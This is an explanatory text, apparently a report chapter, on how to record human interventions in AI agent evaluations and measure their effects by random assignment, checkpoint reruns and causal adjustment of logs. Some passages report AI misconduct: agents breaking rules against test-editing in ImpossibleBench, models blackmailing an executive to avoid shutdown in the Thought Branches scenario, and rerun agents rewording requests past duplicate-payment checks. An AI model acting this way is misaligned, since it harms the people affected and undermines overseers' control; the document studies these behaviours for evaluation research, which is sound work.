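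The operator should write down the reason for an intervention before the outcome is known, because someone who has just watched a run succeed may remember a hunch as a diagnosis. It also helps to record what the intervention prevented. If a user removes input data from a simulation, Souza and Mattoso's record format links that change to the computing tasks that never ran as a result. For agents, the equivalent is to keep the full text of every tool call the operator refused.

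An unrecorded change can distort figures that seem unrelated to it. Souza and colleagues mention Pegasus, a system for running scientific workflows. If someone replaces a program during a run without recording the swap, an average running time may mix the old program with the new one. An unrecorded change of model halfway through an agent run would similarly mix the two models in the agent's success rate.

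A request for "gpt-4" may be answered by a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613", so the record should include both names. It should also include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, a number that starts the random process. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, using the same seed makes the same result "more likely", so a seed does not make an agent run repeatable in the way that LB3D's log made a simulation repeatable.

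The full text matters because harnesses often replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, so what the operator sees may differ from what the model received. The reweighting described earlier also requires the exact text and settings.

Operators are most likely to leave out the times they looked at a run and did nothing. Suppose the logs of 100 runs contain 30 messages, all to agents that had made no progress for an hour. The operator might have looked at such agents 40 times and helped in three cases out of four, or looked 300 times and helped in one out of ten. An analyst can't tell which from the messages alone. With a record of the checks that led to no action, the analyst can also distinguish agents in similar trouble that the operator saw but didn't help from agents that were stuck while the operator was away. Software can log when someone opens a run, but only the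 operator can confirm having read it, so a "no action" button is useful.

### A sample entry

Suppose the engineer with the data-import program had followed the policy above. With invented details, the entry for the correction might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Import task, run 14, intervention 1 |
| Operator | Engineer B (a person); knows the database well; has not seen a solution |
| Time sent | 3:02:10 after the start |
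| Time it reached the model | 3:02:48, just before step 413 |
| What the operator saw | The last 40 steps, the test results, and a timing report with 31 of 38 minutes in database writes |
| State of the run | All 212 tests pass; the import takes 38 minutes, down from 40 at the start |
| Agent's next planned action | Rewrite the file reader's buffer |
| Kind of intervention | Message carrying part of the solution |
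| Instructions before | Make the import twice as fast without breaking any tests |
| Instruction added | Leave the file reader alone and look at the database writes |
| Files the operator changed | None |
| Reason, written at 3:03 | No gain since the first check, and the timings point to the database |
| Rule | Policy version 2, second rule; no deviation |
| Earlier checks without action | 1:00 (import down to 38 minutes); 2:00 (no further gain) |
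| Model and harness | Model version of 3 November; harness 4.2.1; temperature 1.0; no seed; tools unchanged since the start |
| Saved context | Exact text sent to the model at steps 412 and 413 |
| Snapshot | Project files, test database and running programs just before step 413; no network access |
| Outcome, added at 6:05 | All tests pass; the import takes 13 minutes |

The planned next action helps show whether the agent was about to look at the database anyway. In this run the agent was not, at least not immediately. The snapshot allows a stronger check, because an evaluator can rerun the agent from step 413 several times without the message.

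### After the run

The report should state the policy and give the number of checks, interventions of each kind, and deviations from the policy. It should also identify runs with incomplete records, because a missing entry does not mean that nobody intervened.

The report should also include waiting time. In METR's system, an agent's time limit keeps running while it waits for approval, so a slow operator can make a run fail without refusing anything. The report should separately count the runs that the operator ended. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets an operator who cancels a run choose whether to score it or treat it as an error, which can change the success rate.

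### What existing tools record

Inspect comes closest to producing the record described above. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, Inspect labels each message from an operator, so a reader can distinguish it from the original task. It also logs an event when the operator interrupts the agent and another when the operator ends the run. A script can connect through the same channel, so the label "operator" does not prove that a person wrote the message.

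Inspect records approvals in more detail. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the approver's name, the decision, the proposed tool call, any modified version of it, and an optional explanation. Since September 2026, operators have also been able to review the result of a tool call before the model sees it. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that Inspect records each of these decisions, including decisions to let the run continue. The record therefore shows some of the times an operator looked and did not act, but only at tool calls the evaluator selected for review. The documented events for operators' messages and interrupts don't cover an operator who only watches, and an evaluator would have to add a record of what the operator saw and why they sent a message.

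The changelog also shows why the record should include the harness version. Until an update on 6 October 2026, Inspect's entry for a tool call did not show the arguments an approver had substituted, so a reader had to find them in the approval record. Until 25 October, the logged text of an earlier model call could change if the agent later edited a message. A reader who knows the version can tell which of these faults might affect an older log.

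Even a detailed log may not be enough to restart a run. Inspect shortens the recorded input and output of commands in the agent's test environment to 100 lines, and its checkpoints restore only the folders that the evaluator chose to save. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands for changing the limits on how much work runs at once. Evaluators should record any such change, since it could affect how fast an agent works.

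Renan Souza, who led the sedimentation study, has since extended the same approach to AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) links each prompt, model response and tool call to the data it used and the results it produced. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, and an agent chooses among those settings. Since each choice affects later ones, one mistake could spread through thousands of layers. An engineer can use the links to trace a flawed layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it.

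PROV-AGENT could show which later results depended on a particular decision, which most logs can't. But it focuses on what the agent did. Its designers treat Souza's earlier format for human steering as a complement, so an evaluator who wants both would have to combine them. The first version of the software described the agent only by name and identifier, although the format has room for version details.

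OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring data common names so that different companies' tools can read it. Its conventions for agents cover the agent's version, the requested and responding models, the temperature and the seed, but recording the text of messages is optional. A company that keeps the default settings could therefore record every model call in the engineer's run without recording the sentence that redirected it.

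TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, pointed out in August 2026 that the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it allowed. Developers can add custom fields, but other tools may not support them. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August.

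### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

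Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely.

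The 2024 text contains no general duty to log these human interventions. Article 12 does not list them as a category, though an intervention might count as a relevant event, for example if someone stopped a system because it had become dangerous. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those two people, but not to record their reasons.

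Most evaluations of agents fall outside these duties. A coding agent that speeds up a data import is not normally a high-risk system, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could give developers more detailed guidance on which events to record.

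## Measuring the effect of an intervention by random assignment and by reruns

A complete log of the data-import run shows that the engineer's message arrived just before step 413, but not how the run would have gone without it. An evaluator can estimate the average effect of a kind of help by randomly choosing which of many runs receive it and comparing the results. To estimate the effect of one particular message, the evaluator can restore the run to the moment before the message arrived and continue it many times, sometimes with the message and sometimes without.

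### Tossing a coin at each decision

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers assign each participant once, to treatment or control. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* points out that this shows whether a whole health app works but gives little information about which parts of it do. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers assign the same person repeatedly. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing trial designs, describes an app for people who are trying to stop smoking. The app asks how strong the urge to smoke is, then sends or withholds a prompt with equal probability. It never sends one to someone who is driving. According to *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*, a trial of another app, HeartSteps, randomised each person five times a day for 42 days, or up to 210 times in total.

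Sawarni and colleagues brought this design to AI agents in November 2026. They decide beforehand which moments in a run are eligible, such as every time the agent proposes a tool call. At each such moment, the harness records the history so far, holds the proposed call and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a reviewer checks the call before it goes ahead; otherwise it goes ahead unchecked.

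When a coin flip decides which calls are reviewed, the choice doesn't depend on how the run is going. The reviewed and unreviewed calls therefore come, on average, from equally promising runs, which is not the case when operators choose where to intervene.

Human help can follow the same design. Under the policy for the data-import task, the engineer could send one message after two checks without progress. In a randomised version, the engineer would write the message first, and software would then toss a coin to decide whether to send it. Because the engineer writes before the toss, they can't take more care over messages that will be sent, and the log will contain the advice for both groups. Emergency stops to protect customer data should stay outside the experiment, much as the smoking app leaves drivers alone.

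Micro-randomised trials usually measure an outcome soon after the assignment, such as whether the person smokes in the next three hours. Sawarni and colleagues measure the final outcome of the run. Evaluators usually care most about the final outcome, but the effect of any one review on it is harder to detect because everything that happens later also affects it.

### Three effects from the same runs

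Let H be the history of the run up to an eligible moment, let A be 1 if a review follows and 0 if not, and let Y be the final outcome. Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of one review, which they call a "blip", as

b(h) = E[Y | H = h, A = 1] − E[Y | H = h, A = 0],

where E means the average over runs and a coin still decides every later review. They then average b(h) over a group of moments, such as all proposals to cancel an order.

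They also estimate the effect of one review when no others follow it, and the policy gain from a rule such as reviewing every proposed cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything.

These quantities can differ a lot. Suppose an agent misreads an order number and then proposes three tool calls that rely on it. Without a review, it succeeds 50% of the time. A review of any of the three calls corrects the number for good and raises success to 80%, and further reviews add nothing. The effects in percentage points are:

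| | First call | Second call | Third call | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a review if a coin decides later ones | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Effect of a review if no others follow | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 52.5 |

Reviewing all three calls gains 30 points, which matches neither sum. When coin flips decide the other two reviews, a given review matters only if neither of the others happens, which is a quarter of the time. When no reviews follow, a review of the first call is credited with the whole correction, while a review of the second call helps only in the half of runs where the first was not reviewed. Real runs are more complicated because a review can also change how many tool calls the agent makes afterward.

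To estimate the effect with later reviews random, an evaluator could simply compare the average outcomes after reviewed and unreviewed calls. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by first predicting, from the history, the chance of success with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). With a fair coin, each decision then gets a score:

- m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) if the reviewer checked the call;
- m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) if not.

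The average score estimates the effect, even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the true success rates are 70% with a review and 60% without, but the model predicts 50% and 60%. The scores average 0.3 for reviewed calls and −0.1 for unreviewed ones. Half of the calls fall in each group, so the overall average is 0.1, the true effect of ten percentage points. The errors cancel because the evaluator knows the exact probability of a review.

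The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow any given policy. If an agent makes ten tool calls, all ten coins come up tails in only one run out of 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review depends on features of the history, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors, and use the model to subtract the effects of reviews that the policy would not have made. Errors in the model can therefore make the corrected estimate wrong. In the three-call example, runs with coin tosses succeed 76.25% of the time. Each review happens half the time, so the correction subtracts half of 52.5 points, which leaves 50%, the success rate without reviews.

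### What the reviews changed

Sawarni and colleagues tested two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, on τ-bench Retail, where an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. They ran each agent ten times on each of 228 tasks, for 2,280 randomised runs per agent. The reviewer, a stronger model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve a tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. It saw the shop's rules and the conversation but could not query the database.

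Reviews helped GPT-5 nano when it looked up information and when it changed an order. They clearly helped with cancelling orders and changing items, but the result for changing payments was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped. An evaluator who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing lookups altogether.

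To check the modelled policy gains, the researchers ran each of nine GPT-5 nano policies directly, 456 times each. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the randomised runs. This is good evidence that the model was not badly wrong, but the check would not reveal a small bias, because a comparison between two sets of 456 runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points when success is near 50%. The direct test took 4,104 runs for the nine policies alone, while the 2,280 randomised runs covered all nine and the individual tools.

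ToolSandbox is a simulated phone with 33 tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. It scores how closely a run meets the task's requirements, with partial credit. Each agent made 3,096 randomised runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). For all time and calculation tools together, the estimate was 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8).

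The timestamp result needs confirmation because the researchers looked at 49 groups of tool calls and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If reviews had no effect, about one group in 56 would still have an estimate this far from zero in either direction, so finding one among 49 groups by chance would not be surprising. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such results to choose what to test next, in a separate trial with the comparison fixed in advance.

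Their third experiment measured harm. In ImpossibleBench, some coding problems come with tests that contradict each other, and the agent may report this but must not edit the tests. Qwen3.5 Flash, another small model, had up to six attempts per problem. After each of the first five failures, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether to send the model a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules. They analysed 1,218 runs.

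| When the note arrived | Rise in rule violations, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than half of the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80%, but not all, of the tests passed | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Bad advice seems to do more damage late in a run, but the first two rows are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 7. A run also reaches a fifth failure only if the agent has not yet solved the problem, reported it or broken the rules. The runs that get that far therefore differ from those that fail once, and may be easier to mislead at any point. The evidence is stronger for the contrast between nearly finished and barely started work.

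All of these results come from small models, and nobody knows whether reviews would help stronger ones more or less. It is also unclear how well the results predict the effect of human help, because GPT-6 Luna applied the same instructions to every call, while a human reviewer gets tired and learns. The method assumes that one run does not affect another, which is false if an engineer gives better advice on Tuesday because of what went wrong on Monday. People also often step in for reasons that are hard to turn into an eligible moment, such as an agent that sounds too confident. Someone would have to build a reliable detector for such moments before interventions could be randomly assigned at them.

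### Rerunning from a checkpoint

An evaluator can estimate the effect of the engineer's message by continuing the data-import run from its snapshot, with and without the message, much as simulation scientists branched from a checkpoint to find out what a change did. Suppose the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 continuations with the message and 9 of 20 without it. The message then raised the success rate by an estimated 45 percentage points, and the true effect is probably between 20 and 70 points.

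If nobody helps later in either branch, this is the effect of one intervention at one point in one run, with no others following. Keeping the engineer available to help during the reruns would be hard, because after a few of them the engineer would know how the problem ends. The 9 successes out of 20 are also not the agent's success rate on the task, because every rerun starts after three hours of work on the wrong part of the program.

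*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reruns to debug teams of agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, instructs the others. A language model reads a failed run, guesses where it went wrong and edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The team then continues from the saved state, three times for each edit. 18% of these reruns succeeded on two sets of web and general-assistant tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems.

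The main results include no reruns without the edit, so these figures combine the effect of the edit with the chance that a second try succeeds anyway. That chance can be large. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs at random steps, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures from which it rarely recovered when restarted at an early point. On another dataset they cite, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. Because the rate varies this much, an evaluator can't rely on one from another study.

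Canale and Soulis score a correction as the success rate after the corrected action minus the success rate after the agent's original action, with five reruns of each. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. With a better email, the agent succeeded in all five reruns, compared with one out of five with the original. Another proposed correction changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five with the original amount. A gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence that the change did harm.

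Corrections chosen in hindsight can also look better than live ones. In the same study, AI models proposed corrections either after seeing the whole failed run or while watching it step by step, without knowing how it would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45 points in hindsight and by 31 live. The three other models tested in both ways showed no clear difference. To estimate what an operator achieves in practice, an evaluator should do the reruns with the message the operator sent, not one chosen after the outcome was known.

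A message may also help just by interrupting the agent. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes an experiment with security agents that accounts for this by running each task without a message, with a useful message, and with a placebo message sent at the same moment as the useful one. The difference in results between the useful message and the placebo measures the effect of the information itself. In the engineer's case, the placebo could be "Please continue with the task."

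Sometimes the agent doesn't carry out the correction. Ma and colleagues classified 29% to 67% of their tests on the web and general-assistant tasks as inconclusive, often for this reason. In one case, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. Such cases help identify missing tools. Adding a tool for scrolling and improving PDF handling made several of the failures repairable. An evaluator who measures the effect of a message should still count cases where the agent can't follow it, because the user's advice has no benefit in those cases.

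### Finding the step that mattered

Researchers can also use reruns to find the step that caused a run to fail. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced one step at a time and recomputed everything after it. They tried up to three replacements for each step and counted the step as a cause of the failure if any of them made the run succeed. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

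Counting the best of three tries makes a step look more important than it is. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns anyway, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time, even if the replacements do nothing. The method repeats the three tries for every step. For the two web-search benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome instead of running the agent again. A manual check confirmed about 91% of the claimed repairs on one benchmark and 86% on the other.

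The model that proposed the replacements could also see the correct answer. When the answer was withheld, the repair rate on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions, fell by 21 percentage points, from about 22% in the main results. There was no similar drop on programming tasks, where tests can check a repair. The results on search questions therefore reflect help from an operator who has seen the solution more closely than help from an ordinary user.

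*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts with a simpler test, rerunning a step many times without changing anything. Each time, the agent chooses again from the same state and continues to the end. If it usually succeeds, it could still have avoided the failure at that step.

Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so an irrelevant early step will seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the later decision that determined the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer message tricks a support agent into giving a refund. The refund is the harmful act, but the agent commits to it one step earlier, when it decides to pay. An operator who wants to prevent the refund has to step in by then.

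If two steps cause a failure only in combination, testing them one at a time gives each of them either all of the blame or none. Shah also offers a method that divides the blame. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In the earlier example, it would credit each of the three reviews with 10 of the 30 points. This is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of dropping a review. If an operator dropped one of the three, the success rate would stay at 80%.

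Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one model it identified the decisive step, and in another it assigned almost equal shares of the responsibility to two steps that jointly caused the outcome. The method has not yet been shown to be as accurate on real agents, and Shah excludes tools that change anything in the outside world.

### How many reruns it takes

The number of reruns depends mainly on the size of the effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the message, the usual formula for the number in each arm is

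n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm if the message has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. For success rates of 55% and 45%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 reruns in each arm.

| Success without → with the message | Reruns needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 47.5% → 52.5% | about 1,570 |
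| 45% → 55% | about 390 |
| 40% → 60% | about 95 |
| 35% → 65% | about 40 |

The data-import run took another three hours after the message, so the 780 reruns needed to detect a ten-point effect there would take about 2,300 hours of agent time. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total agent time. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores an agent's environment within milliseconds, which makes branching faster, but the agent still has to do the remaining work in every branch.

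With three reruns in each arm, even three successes against none would arise by chance one time in ten. The three reruns per edit in *DoVer* are therefore too few to judge a single edit, but averaging them over the dozens of edits in each dataset is more informative.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a certain kind of message helps should also spread the reruns over many runs. Using all 780 on one checkpoint would measure the effect of one message precisely but provide almost no information about other messages of that kind. Spreading them can also reduce the number of reruns needed. Suppose the agent succeeds about 90% of the time from half of the checkpoints and about 10% from the rest, and the message raises the success rate by ten percentage points at every checkpoint. About 140 reruns per arm are then enough, because comparing the two arms within each checkpoint removes the large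 differences between checkpoints.

### When a restored run differs from the original

A rerun shows what would have happened in the original run only if the evaluator has restored its state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

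The snapshots did not save the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All five copies of each snapshot restarted from the same wrong position, so they matched one another exactly, and comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

Even with these errors, the comparison between the two arms is fair if both start from the same restored state, although it may describe a slightly different situation from the one the engineer faced. In this experiment the final scores never differed, because the program retried any tool call that failed. A language model might instead change its plan after a failed call, and the researchers did not test that.

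Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed earlier rerun methods, including those of Ma and colleagues and Shah, and found no reports of how closely restored runs matched the originals. They recommend continuing some reruns without any change and comparing them with the original run. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded action produces exactly the same result again before they make a correction, which is possible because their simulated shop involves no chance. The agents' behavior still varies, and Canale and Soulis kept only 103 of 143 candidate runs because the others ended too unpredictably when restarted. Their results therefore apply to failures and successes that tend to repeat.

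More reruns don't correct for a faulty restoration. Averaging reduces random noise but, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes, generally can't remove a systematic shift. A common cause of faulty restoration is saving only part of the state. According to *DeltaBox*, some coding agents' harnesses restore the project files but not running programs, so a program may still hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk.

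Changes outside the saved environment are a bigger problem, because restoring a snapshot can't undo them. *ACRFence* (2026) adds that agents word their requests differently after a restoration, which can get them past a service's checks for duplicates. A payment service might reject an exact repeat of an order but accept a reworded one, so each rerun could spend real money. For such tasks, an evaluator can simulate the outside services or avoid reruns.

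### Text that the model would not have written

An evaluator who edits an agent's history may create a situation that the agent would never have reached. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models then blackmail the executive. The researchers edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern.

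Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, changed the blackmail rate very little on average. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose ones that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model's next few lines showed no reaction to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the sentences it had generated. An evaluator who tests with handwritten text could therefore conclude that doubt makes no difference to the model, when the model had merely not reacted to a sentence that didn't fit.

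This problem applies mainly to edits of the agent's own reasoning or earlier messages. An operator's message normally arrives as text from the user, and it is normal for user text to contain things the model would not write. Models also respond very differently to the same text depending on its apparent author. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who presented the same false claim either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was not presented as their own thought. A rerun should therefore deliver the engineer's message exactly as the original run did, because pasting the advice into the agent's notes would test a different intervention.

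Inserted text sometimes works. Wu and colleagues got models to accept a user's correction by adding a few sentences written as if by the model. The safest course is to test a few versions of an edit and see whether they have similar effects.

Macar and colleagues also found that models often return to an idea after someone has removed it. The researchers had to remove some sentences repeatedly before the idea stopped coming back. Similarly, the data-import agent might think of the database on its own an hour after the evaluator withholds the engineer's message. Reruns that continue to the end of the task account for this, while comparing only the next few steps would exaggerate the value of the advice. But full reruns take a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues used 100 for every sentence they studied, and they name the computation required as the main limitation of their approach.

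### Choosing between the two methods

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute over one message in one run | Reruns | A coin gives only averages over many runs |
| A kind of help that operators give in most runs | Random assignment | Every run adds to the estimate |
| A problem that rarely occurs | Reruns | A coin would seldom get the chance to decide |
| Live websites, payments or emails | Random assignment | It never has to restore anything |
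| An operator who stays on duty to the end | Random assignment | Each run is new to the operator |
| Several possible rules for when to help | Random assignment, then a direct test of the best rule | The same runs can evaluate all of the rules |

When a problem is rare, random assignment can take much more computation than rerunning from a saved state. If an agent gets stuck on an expired password in one run out of 50, an evaluator would need about 39,000 runs to reach that point 780 times and randomly decide each time whether to intervene. The evaluator could instead save the state whenever the problem occurs and rerun from there.

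Random assignment withholds help from half of the eligible runs, which is a drawback in everyday use. A company may accept that for a slow data import but not for a customer's refund. The odds don't have to be even, however. An operator could help in 90% of eligible cases and hold back in 10%, as long as the log records the probability. The estimate would then need nearly three times as many cases for the same precision, but far fewer customers would go without help.

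If operators helped whenever they saw fit and nobody saved a snapshot, the evaluator cannot use random assignment or reruns afterwards and has only the logs.

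## Reading logs from runs where people intervened as they saw fit

Most steered runs happen in ordinary work, where operators help when they think an agent needs it. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. They mostly step in when the agent departs from the task's intent, scope or direction, so the runs they leave alone tend to be those that were already going well.

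Epidemiologists call the resulting bias confounding by indication. Doctors prescribe the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on a strong drug may die more often than others even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. The illness is the "indication", or reason, for giving the drug, just as an agent's trouble is the reason for giving a hint.

### How help can appear to do harm

Suppose an operator watches an agent work on 40 hard tasks and 60 easy ones, and helps whenever it seems necessary.

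| | Steered runs that succeed | Untouched runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 12 of 30 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Easy tasks | 10 of 10 (100%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| All tasks | 22 of 40 (55%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |

The help raised success by 20 percentage points on hard tasks and by 10 on easy ones. It looks harmful in the totals because 30 of the 40 steered runs were on hard tasks, compared with 10 of the 60 untouched runs.

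If the log records how hard each task was, an analyst can compare steered and unsteered runs separately for hard and easy tasks, then average the two differences in success rate. Weighting the differences by the number of tasks gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points, the estimated gain from helping in every run (76% success) instead of none (62%). Weighting them by the number of steered runs gives 17.5 points, the estimated gain from the help the operator actually gave, mostly on hard tasks.

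Ten untouched runs on hard tasks are too few to estimate either figure reliably. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in at least four of ten runs, and four successes would have erased the difference on hard tasks.

More runs would fix that, but not the other weakness, which is that operators react to much more than difficulty. Within the hard tasks, the operator may have helped the agents that seemed most confused, in which case the 20-point difference understates the effect of help. If the operator instead gave up on hopeless runs and helped the ones that were nearly finished, it overstates the effect. We can't tell from the success rates alone which of these happened.

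The bias is visible in *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), because the outcome of every attempt without help is known. A small language model, the "student", first attempted 1,500 problems alone. Larger models, the "teachers", could then interrupt its reasoning with one message, and the student continued from that point. In one version, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to interrupt. They interrupted on 54% of the problems, but on less than 3% of those the student had solved.

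The student solved 43% of the problems alone, so these averages imply that more than 90% of the attempts without a message were correct. Only a little over 30% of the attempts with a message were correct, even after the help. Accuracy on those problems had still risen by 30 points, though some of that rise may be due to the second try. Someone who saw only the final results would wrongly conclude that the messages made the student much less accurate.

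Published comparisons of real use can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in which an automatic classifier checked them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the automatic ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

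The classifier may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic does not report randomly assigning users to the two modes. The company recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and users who follow this advice put their riskiest work in the manual group. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 24 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the percentages would be the same 6.3% and 2.4%.

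Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids both problems. Partway through each session, the tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission request, and the classifier later judged the same commands. The testers blocked 13.6% of them and the classifier blocked 89%. This is good evidence that the classifier catches a larger share of dangerous commands than people do, although testers with no code of their own at stake may have been less careful than usual.

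### When one hint affects the next

Comparing similar runs is harder when an operator helps more than once, because the first hint changes the situation that prompts the second. Suppose an operator sends an early hint in 100 runs and none in another 100, before seeing how any of them are going. Two hours in, some agents are on track and others are stuck. The operator then sends a late hint to half of the stuck agents.

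| State after two hours | With an early hint | Without an early hint |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 80 runs, 72 succeed | 40 runs, 36 succeed |
| Stuck, then a late hint | 10 runs, 5 succeed | 30 runs, 15 succeed |
| Stuck, no late hint | 10 runs, 1 succeeds | 30 runs, 3 succeed |
| All | 100 runs, 78 succeed | 100 runs, 54 succeed |

An analyst wants to know how much the early hint helps an agent that gets no later hints. Comparing the totals gives a gain of 24 points, which is too low because late hints rescued more of the runs that had no early one. Dropping every run with a late hint gives 81% with the early hint and 56% without it, a gain of 25 points. This is also too low, because more stuck runs are dropped from the group without an early hint.

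The early hint works by getting more agents on track. Comparing only runs in the same state after two hours removes this effect and shows no gain, because agents on track succeed 90% of the time with or without the hint.

James Robins, an epidemiologist at Harvard, has developed methods for this problem since the 1980s. One of them gives some runs extra weight. Half of the stuck agents got no late hint, so each of those runs counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar run that did get one. The group with an early hint then has 72 + 2 × 1 = 74 successes in 100 runs, and the other group has 36 + 2 × 3 = 42. The early hint alone therefore raises the success rate by 32 percentage points.

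Robins's "g-formula" gives the same answer with a different calculation. It multiplies the share of agents in each state by their success rate without a late hint and adds the results. This gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% with the early hint and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% without it. Robins also introduced the "blips" that Sawarni and colleagues estimated. They used a coin to decide on each review, so they knew its probability, whereas an analyst of ordinary logs has to estimate how likely the operator was to help in each situation.

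These methods have reversed a conclusion in medicine. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) studied zidovudine, an early HIV drug that doctors gave mainly to men whose immune cell counts had fallen. Men who took it died at 3.6 times the rate of those who did not. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start of the study lowered the ratio to 2.3. Weighting for changes in their condition during the study lowered it to 0.7. This suggests the drug protected them, although the 95% confidence interval reached 1.0 (no effect).

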